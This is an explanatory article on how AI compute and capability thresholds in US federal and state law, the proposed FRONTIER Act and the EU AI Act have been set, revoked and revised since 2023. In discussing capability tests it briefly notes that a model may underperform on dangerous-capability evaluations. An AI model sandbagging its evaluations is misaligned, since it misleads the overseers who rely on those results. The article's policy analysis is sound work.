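# How AI Compute and Capability Thresholds Have Been Relaxed and Revised Since 2023

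## What are compute and capability thresholds, and what counts as moving one?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a legal duty or presumption applies. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. The United States set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order in October 2023 and revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others publish capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which they write and revise themselves. Nothing in a model changes abruptly at any of these thresholds, and the people who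 set them can move them.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. This total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an NVIDIA A100, a common AI processor with a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. Multiplying that figure by the number of processors and the number of weeks gives a hardware-based estimate of training compute.

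The other estimate starts from the model's design. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, it counts only the parameters active on each token. The approximation also works well for older models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters and was trained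 on 300 billion tokens. It gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a better example for present purposes, because Meta published both inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta reports the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the 2023 US threshold, so the model, released in July 2024, was above the first and below the second. About 200,000 A100s would need a week to do that much computation at their rated speed, which they never sustain in practice.

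Heim and Koessler interpret the difference between the two thresholds as deliberate. The US threshold was higher than any model that developers had officially reported by July 2024 and was therefore aimed at future systems, while the EU threshold covered the most advanced models already on the market.

### Why regulators count compute and developers describe abilities

Training compute is a good measure for identifying which risky models a regulator should watch, preferably before they go on sale. Developers plan large, expensive runs carefully, so they can state the figure before training begins, and calculating it costs almost nothing. A cloud provider can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Evading a compute threshold is also hard, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods ends up with a weaker model. A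 high threshold also exempts small actors, since runs that large are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. Their estimates cover only the final training run and assume a chip rental price they acknowledge is optimistic.

The case for compute thresholds depends on the claim that compute tracks risk, which is also the claim critics dispute most. More compute lowers a model's "loss", its error in prediction, in a regular pattern described by scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. None of these relationships is exact, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". Some high-compute models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous. They therefore argue that compute should serve as an initial filter that triggers notification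 and closer testing, and that the test results should decide which safeguards a model needs. The general principle is that crude measures should trigger only light duties. They cite the EU's Digital Services Act as a precedent, since it places extra duties on online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users. The number of users doesn't measure harm either, but it helps regulators decide which platforms to examine.

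*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a later and almost identically titled external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, still rates compute the best proxy available before deployment. But it finds that compute's correlation with capability has weakened, partly because newer systems gain ability from extra computation when answering and from training data that other models generate. Heim is an author of both papers, so the second is better read as an update by a sympathetic expert than as independent confirmation.

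A capability threshold, such as the ability to help build a weapon, is much more closely tied to harm than a compute threshold is, but it does poorly on nearly everything else a regulator wants. Evaluators struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result considerably. Developers can choose tests that suit them, and a model may underperform on those tests. Results are available only during or after training, and outsiders need access to the model to check them.

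Most of these drawbacks matter less to a company testing its own model, because it already has the model, staff and tools. This probably explains much of why developers chose capability thresholds. With these thresholds, they can also expect to avoid costly safeguards on models that are large but harmless, which was an explicit attraction from the start. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) as a way to contain a risk without imposing difficult and costly measures on models that do not pose it. He also thought it was a good compromise because people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who never expect them can agree to the same conditional commitment.

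The promise is that if a model has capability X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if Y is not ready. In Karnofsky's worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give the actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y requires the developer to deploy the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract such advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model or even keep it.

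Finding out whether X is true is the hard part. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices some laboratory equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group who had only public resources. Researchers can instead use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, which are slow and expensive, or question-and-answer tests, which are quick but much easier than the real thing. A model that fails an easy test is presumably far from the threshold, but a model that passes may or may not have reached it. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore suggests a buffer, so that safeguards become due when the tests suggest that the ability is near. In practice, a capability threshold consists of a written description of an ability and a set of tests that may not measure it accurately.

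### Why some lines hold

Both kinds of threshold draw a sharp line through something that varies by degree. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave the classic account of such lines in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining and limited war first published in 1960. Two parties who would each rather concede than fail to agree need a point from which neither expects the other to retreat further, and that point has to stand out from its neighbours. A negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent can come down to 50 and hold there, but if he goes to 49, the other side assumes he will keep conceding. Retreating troops can make a stand at a river because both armies recognise it as the place to stop, and there may be no such place a mile behind it. Someone defending a conspicuous line can ask "If not here, where?" without having to prove that the line is the best one.

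Schelling's strongest examples are weapons. In the Second World War the two sides kept, largely without negotiation, to a rule of no poison gas. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. He noted that nuclear weapons had come to vary almost continuously in size and use, so anyone could draw a line anywhere short of total non-use, and he thought this was why no particular line could be defended. He concluded that limits of this sort must be "qualitative and discrete". They depend on what each side expects of the other, so one breach can do lasting damage. After a first nuclear use, the next war would begin without a tradition of non-use. Schelling made the same point about territory in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, where he imagined that a country that let an invader have California would struggle to persuade him that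 it meant to fight for Texas.

On this account 10^25 FLOP is a weak line, because no one can name a property that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has and one trained with 9 × 10^24 lacks. It is a round number, and Schelling observed that bargains over quantities tend toward round figures. His example is the formula for contributions to the United Nations' relief agency of the 1940s, which was a flat 1 per cent of national product. But 10^26 is just as round, so anyone who wants to leave 10^25 has an obvious next stopping place ten times higher.

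People can still argue over degree with a capability threshold, because nobody has fixed what percentage counts as a "substantial chance". The threshold looks sturdier, more like "no gas", because whether a model can take a novice through the process seems to have a yes-or-no answer.

The analogy is imperfect. Schelling wrote about adversaries who watch each other and retaliate, whereas a company that rewrites its own threshold breaks no truce. His limits were also mostly unspoken, while AI thresholds are nearly all written down. In his Nobel lecture, reposted as *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, he remarked that tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones, because they exist in people's minds and not on "destructible paper".

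### The parts of a threshold and the ways of moving it

Heim and Koessler ask five questions of any such rule: which risks it addresses, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value the threshold is set at, and what requirements apply. To follow changes over time, it is more useful to also ask how the metric is measured and who can amend the rule.

| Part | EU compute presumption | Karnofsky's weapons-advice example |
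|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Training compute | Ability to coach someone through making and releasing a weapon |
| Value | 10^25 FLOP | A "substantial chance" of success |
| Measuring rule | Which computation counts towards the total | Which tests stand in for the ability, and with how much buffer |
| Consequence | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Safeguards that hold against determined misuse and theft, or no deployment and no storage |
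| Who may change it | The European Commission, by delegated act (a power to amend set parts of a law without full legislation) | The developer, or a regulator that adopts the rule |

There are six ways to move a threshold: repealing it, changing its value, redefining the capability, changing the measurement rule, weakening the consequence of crossing it, or leaving the text unchanged while technology advances. These are working categories for comparing cases and don't come from any statute or company framework. Real revisions often combine several of them.

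The bluntest way to change a threshold is to repeal it, so that it no longer applies to any model. Another is to change the number. Raising a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would exempt Llama 3.1 405B and every other model trained with an amount of compute between the two. Capability thresholds usually have no number to raise, so a third way is for the developer to redefine the ability. For example, if the definition changes from helping a novice with the hardest steps to carrying a novice through the entire process, a model must be able to do more before it crosses the threshold.

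Changing how a threshold is measured is less visible than changing the stated threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only "pre-training", the main large run, and leave out the later fine-tuning that shapes a model's behaviour. The AI Act's recitals count both. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the compute used in pre-training, though they knew of a large model where it had added about 14 per cent. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and a further 14 per cent of fine-tuning would be under the EU's 10^25 line by their rule, but over it by the Act's, at 1.03 × 10^25. With a capability threshold, a developer can get a similar effect by using a harder test or a smaller buffer, without changing the description of the ability.

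A revision can also leave the threshold unchanged but weaken what happens when a model crosses it, for example by requiring a report instead of a pause.

The last way is drift, in which a threshold stays the same while technology changes. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute for notable models had been growing about fourfold a year, and the amount of compute a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models and smaller firms over time. Better algorithms have the opposite effect because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a model as capable as those the threshold first covered can later fall below it. Capability tests drift as well. A test that compares novices using the model with novices using only public resources will show a smaller difference once those resources include good AI models.

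Drift makes it harder to say whether a threshold has moved, because a fixed number covers a changing part of the field. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, for instance by staying a factor of ten below the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Under either scheme, the number would change constantly, but the rule would keep covering roughly the same part of the field.

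A revision relaxes a threshold if fewer models fall under it or lighter consequences follow, and tightens it in the opposite case. Whether the revision is also a correction depends on the reasons for it. Heim and Koessler expect compute thresholds set as a precaution to rise as regulators learn which models are harmless. Raising a threshold on that evidence both relaxes and corrects it. A regulator might instead raise it because cheaper computing has brought too many small firms into scope. In that case the newly exempt models are as risky as before, and Heim and Koessler say that society then carries more risk. Those who revise a threshold prefer to call the change a correction, and that claim is more credible when the evidence for it, such as test results on models just above the old threshold, was public before the change.

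## How were the United States' compute reporting thresholds revoked, and what replaced them?

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Under the order, a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report to the federal government, but crossing the threshold had no other consequence. Congress has not restored a federal compute threshold. California and New York have adopted the same threshold with broader duties, and a bill in the House of Representatives would also use it and override the state laws.

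### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order set three reporting thresholds (Federal Register, 2023). The general one applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations made it harder for developers to avoid the limit by doing part of the training in whole numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. GPT-3, which was trained on text, used about three times that much compute. Section 4.2 gives no derivation for either number.

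The remaining threshold, for hardware, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in a single data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At the A100's rated speed, that is about 320,000 chips. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at 40 per cent the same run would take about a month. The government would therefore have known about the clusters that could quickly train a model above the threshold, whether or not their owners had announced one.

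Developers of models above the thresholds had to describe current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they guarded those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, this meant the results of any tests the company had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication. These reporting duties gave Commerce no power to approve a model, delay it or order changes.

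The order also told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. Until Commerce chose a better test, a model qualified if training it took more than 10^26 operations and was done on a cluster of the size just described. The order based this requirement on emergency powers over foreign cyber threats, and the duties on domestic companies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about American industry's capacity to support national defence.

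The thresholds in the order applied only until Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting. Commerce was to do this after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis". It could have raised or lowered the 10^26 threshold, or replaced compute with another measure, without asking the president to amend the order.

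### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS then proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September.

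Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or expected to start one within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven consecutive quarters and could then stop reporting. Companies' answers would stay confidential because the Defense Production Act forbids disclosing them unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence.

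BIS's proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and left the 10^23 threshold for biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would cover fewer of them, but it also dropped the reference to a single data centre, which could cover machines spread over several sites. Cluster speed would be counted "without sparsity"; sparsity is a chip feature that skips zeros and can double a processor's advertised speed. The proposal also defined training to include fine-tuning. Most of these changes affect how compute is measured, and some would broaden reporting while others would narrow it, so the proposal was neither a clear relaxation nor a clear tightening.

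BIS estimated at the time that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It wrote that the 10^26 threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It also estimated that reporting would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15 respondents, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time, at companies whose training runs cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

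The rule's legal basis was easier to attack than the workload it imposed. BIS reasoned that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, that more general models would improve those products, and that foreign governments were trying to do the same. The United States therefore needed to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable enough for military use and whether adversaries could steal or disable them. These are reasonable subjects for an industrial survey. BIS also wanted the results of biological-weapons tests because they would help the government decide where to invest in defence, but those results are less clearly connected to industrial capacity. Republican critics in Congress had complained since early 2024 that the administration was stretching a law about defence production into a law about AI safety. The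 order was revoked before any court ruled on the question.

Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. BIS issued no final rule before the change of administration, and AGORA, a public database of AI policy documents, lists the measure as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The only collection BIS is known to have carried out under the model and cluster thresholds was the survey of January 2024.

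### Two orders in four days

Trump ended the reporting thresholds on 20 January 2025 by signing Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Section 2 revokes 78 orders and memoranda of the previous administration, on matters from border policy to vaccination, and lists Executive Order 14110 as item (ggg) (Federal Register, 2025). In the opening paragraph, Trump condemns diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI, so he gave no reason in the order specific to the thresholds.

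Trump gave a reason for the revocation on 23 January in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he cites as Executive Order 14179 in a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A White House (2025) letter to the Speaker of the House, dated 17 March, confirms that Executive Order 14148 had revoked Biden's order. Some secondary accounts credit 14179 instead, and its wording is easy to misread because its first section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But section 5 already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which was Biden's order.

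Under the second order, the president's advisers for science and technology, AI and crypto, and national security were to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's Executive Order 14110, and identify any that might obstruct a new policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could while the formal steps were pending. The unfinished reporting rule needed none of these steps because it had never been binding. Commerce still had the Defense Production Act and an older order delegating authority under it, which BIS had cited in its proposal, but it was no longer under instruction to use them on AI models.

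Trump argued that existing AI policies were barriers to American innovation, and that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In a fact sheet issued with the second order, the White House called the requirements of Biden's order unnecessarily burdensome. That complaint covered a very long order, much of it about civil rights, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI. It is weak when applied to the compute thresholds alone. BIS had published its estimate of 5,000 hours for the reporting duty four months earlier, and nobody in the new administration offered a different figure when revoking the duty. The 10^26 rule fits fairly well with Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should trigger only light duties.

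A better argument against the thresholds is that they might have led to stricter rules. BIS reserved the right to ask questions beyond those it listed, and it expected the number of covered companies to grow, so a company could reasonably fear that a filing requirement would be the first step towards a licence. But BIS also expected to update the thresholds in ways that might limit that growth, and the order allowed it to do so. If the number had been the problem, Commerce could have raised it. Trump instead repealed the whole order, as his party had promised in its platform the previous July, and the record contains no claim that 10^26 was the wrong value.

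### Whether any model crossed 10^26 in time

At least one model, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute from public information, puts Grok-3's total at roughly 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Musk wrote in the first days of January 2025 that its pre-training was complete, and xAI released it on 17 February. If the estimate is about right and training ran at a steady pace, Grok-3 would have passed 10^26 about a quarter of the way through, before the end of 2024.

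The estimate is uncertain because it depends on how many chips xAI used and for how long, and some of the computing may have come after pre-training. But Grok-3 would fall below the threshold only if the estimate were at least four times too high. The reporting duty also covered planned training, so it would have applied to xAI before the run reached 10^26. Whether xAI reported anything is not public, and may never be because of the confidentiality rule.

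For most of the time it was in force, the threshold was above the training compute of every known model, as its designers had intended. Grok-3 had only just become the first to exceed it when Trump revoked the order. Nothing suggests that this prompted the revocation. Republicans had promised in the summer of 2024 to repeal the order, before anyone outside xAI knew that Grok-3 would exceed the threshold, and Trump revoked the order along with 77 other measures that have nothing to do with training compute.

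### The threshold on exporting model weights

The 10^26 threshold also remained in export law for a few months. On 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Most of it limited how many advanced chips companies could ship to different groups of countries. It also introduced the first American export control on model weights, requiring a licence to send the weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations to most of the world. The rule was issued under export-control law, not Order 14110, so the revocation did not cancel it.

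The control applied only to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Models with published weights were exempt, since licensing cannot restrict access to files that anyone may already have downloaded. Closed models less powerful than the best open model were also exempt. This second exemption made no practical difference when BIS published the rule, because Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, was well below 10^26. But once someone published a model above 10^26, the effective threshold for closed models would have risen with it. Heim and Koessler's self-adjusting threshold follows the largest training run, while this one would have followed the largest run that produced a published model. This makes sense for an export control, as there is little point in restricting a closed model when a foreign buyer can download a better one.

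Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier. Those reasons mainly concern chips and diplomacy. BIS dropped the threshold for model weights along with the rest of the framework, much as the reporting thresholds had ended with the rest of Biden's order.

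After the announcement, the government was slow to repeal the framework formally. According to a notice in its regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS "intends to rescind portions" of the framework and issue something more streamlined. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, and that an official called the discussions about it preliminary. The trade site BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that the agenda still listed a project to rescind the 2025 framework formally. On this evidence, the 10^26 control on weights was still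 in the regulations in the spring of 2026, ten months after the government stopped enforcing it.

### The same number in state law

State legislators began using the 10^26 threshold before the federal government dropped it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill with the same threshold. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in 2026.

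| Law | Compute threshold | Added condition | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, means of full shutdown, yearly outside audit, no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, California (in force January 2026) | More than 10^26, with later fine-tuning included | Revenue above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Published safety framework, transparency reports, reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
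| RAISE Act, New York, as amended (in force January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million a year | Published safety framework, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |

Newsom's veto message mainly criticised the threshold. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection applies in full to SB 53, which he signed, because the text reproduced by CounselStack defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

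By then, the duties attached to the threshold had changed. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and made them liable if they did. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk, follow that description and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Newsom's signing of SB 53 suggests that he could accept an imprecise threshold when it led mostly to disclosure. Industry opposition, intense in 2024 and much milder in 2025, suggests that companies could too.

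New York made a similar change within a single act. The 2025 text also barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the amendments removed that ban. They changed the test for which developers were covered, from having spent more than $100 million on computing for their largest models to California's test of $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory that spends heavily on computing but has little revenue would therefore be covered by the original text but not the amended one. Both changes relaxed the act, though its compute threshold stayed at 10^26.

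Illinois has its own frontier-safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, groups it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related statutes. The summary is a guide to the federal bill that would override all three.

The two California measures differ over who could change the compute threshold. SB 1047 would have fixed it at 10^26 until the start of 2027, after which a state agency would have set it by regulation. SB 53 gives no agency that power. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must assess each year whether the definitions still suit the technology and send recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to act on them. Executive Order 14110 was closer to SB 1047 because it left the threshold to officials.

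State law has therefore restored a 10^26 threshold, but with different disclosure requirements. Biden's order would have given the federal government confidential information about training runs before they took place, and about the computing clusters that made them possible. The state laws instead require developers to publish an account of their own safety practices and report serious incidents to state officials. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent of the order's separate thresholds for clusters and biological models.

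### The attempts to override the states

Federal pre-emption, in which an act of Congress displaces state law on the same subject, would remove even these thresholds. Its supporters object to a patchwork of state laws, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, warned in a statement of "50 different state regulatory regimes" (AP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). This argument is weak for the compute threshold, because California and New York use the same number and, since New York's amendments, the same revenue test. The two states still differ in deadlines, penalties and the office that receives the reports. The argument is stronger for state AI laws in general, which range from rules on chatbots to rules on disclosure by doctors.

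Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered Commerce to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this worked only as financial pressure. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately. In March 2026 the White House went back to asking Congress for a law. By June the effort to pressure states through the order had stalled, according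 to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, responded on 4 June with a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use the models. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. The sponsors then split it into 11 bills, and on 23 July they introduced the part about the most powerful models as the FRONTIER Act.

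The bill would bring 10^26 back into federal law. As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model almost exactly as SB 53 does, with fine-tuning included, and then sorts developers by money. The amounts are totals for a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
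| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report before deployment, incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The June draft had used California's $500 million revenue test. The spending test restores coverage of some developers that New York's amendments excluded, because a laboratory with a billion dollars in development costs needs only modest sales to qualify as large.

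The bill's consequences for developers would go well beyond anything in Biden's order. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. A developer that defied an order could owe $10 million per violation per day. Developers could contest an order at a hearing where the Secretary bears the burden of justifying it. The bill would also require developers to publicly justify material changes to their safety frameworks.

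The bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review its compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion with its basis, a firmer duty than the one in Biden's order. The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, so any change made by regulation would relax them. Yet the bill also tells the official to choose the level that best captures models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, but better algorithms can be a reason to lower it, which only Congress could do.

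Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. This is narrower than the June draft, which covered the development of AI models in general. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at existing statutes in California, New York and Illinois, which is hard to reconcile with the word "new". If the clause works as her office intends, it would replace the three state regimes with one federal regime that uses the same threshold, run by an official who can raise that threshold but not lower it.

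The executive branch has returned to a milder form of oversight. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands national-security review of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's Executive Order 14110, but describes the oversight as voluntary, with no licence or advance clearance. The new order doesn't restore 14110's requirement that companies above the threshold report.

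The FRONTIER Act has not become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte said on 17 September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill this Congress does not pass lapses in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Until Congress acts, SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January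 2027.

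## What has happened to the EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption?

In December 2026 the AI Act still presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, as it had since it became law in 2024. Like Biden's order, the Act instructs officials to keep its threshold up to date. France and Germany have asked for a higher threshold, well-known researchers have supported a revision, and the European Commission could make the change without new legislation. The Commission planned to brief national governments on an update in September 2025 but has published no draft.

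### How a model acquires the status, and how it can lose it

The text in force, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it individually because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of users, the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

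The 10^25 figure is part of the capability test. Under paragraph 2, a model trained with more computation than that is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Under paragraph 3, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold, or to supplement it with benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the paragraph sets no review date. The Commission may raise or lower the threshold, whereas the official in the FRONTIER Act could only raise it.

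The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. That standard rises as the best models improve, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. The legislators called 10^25 an "initial threshold" in the preamble (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111*) and wrote that it should be adjusted for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. They also wanted benchmarks added and allowed for thresholds that consider how many users a model may affect. They did not say whether they expected the number to rise or fall.

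Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to make that estimate before a large training run begins. A provider may then contest the classification with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Pointing to safeguards is not enough, because they don't change what the underlying model can do. The heavier duties apply as soon as the model meets the threshold, and they end only if and when the Commission accepts the provider's argument. The Act describes successful rebuttals as happening "exceptionally", which suited a threshold that only the leading models exceeded.

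Legally, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP could still have high-impact capabilities, because exceeding this threshold is only one way to establish them. In practice, the Commission does not expect the provider of a model below the threshold to notify it or take on the extra duties unless it has designated that model. The threshold now largely determines which models are treated as having high-impact capabilities, so its exact value matters more than the wording of Article 51 suggests.

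### What the status costs a provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and intrusion.

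Below the threshold, a developer that publishes its weights under a free licence is exempt from the documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. A developer that crosses the threshold also loses these exemptions.

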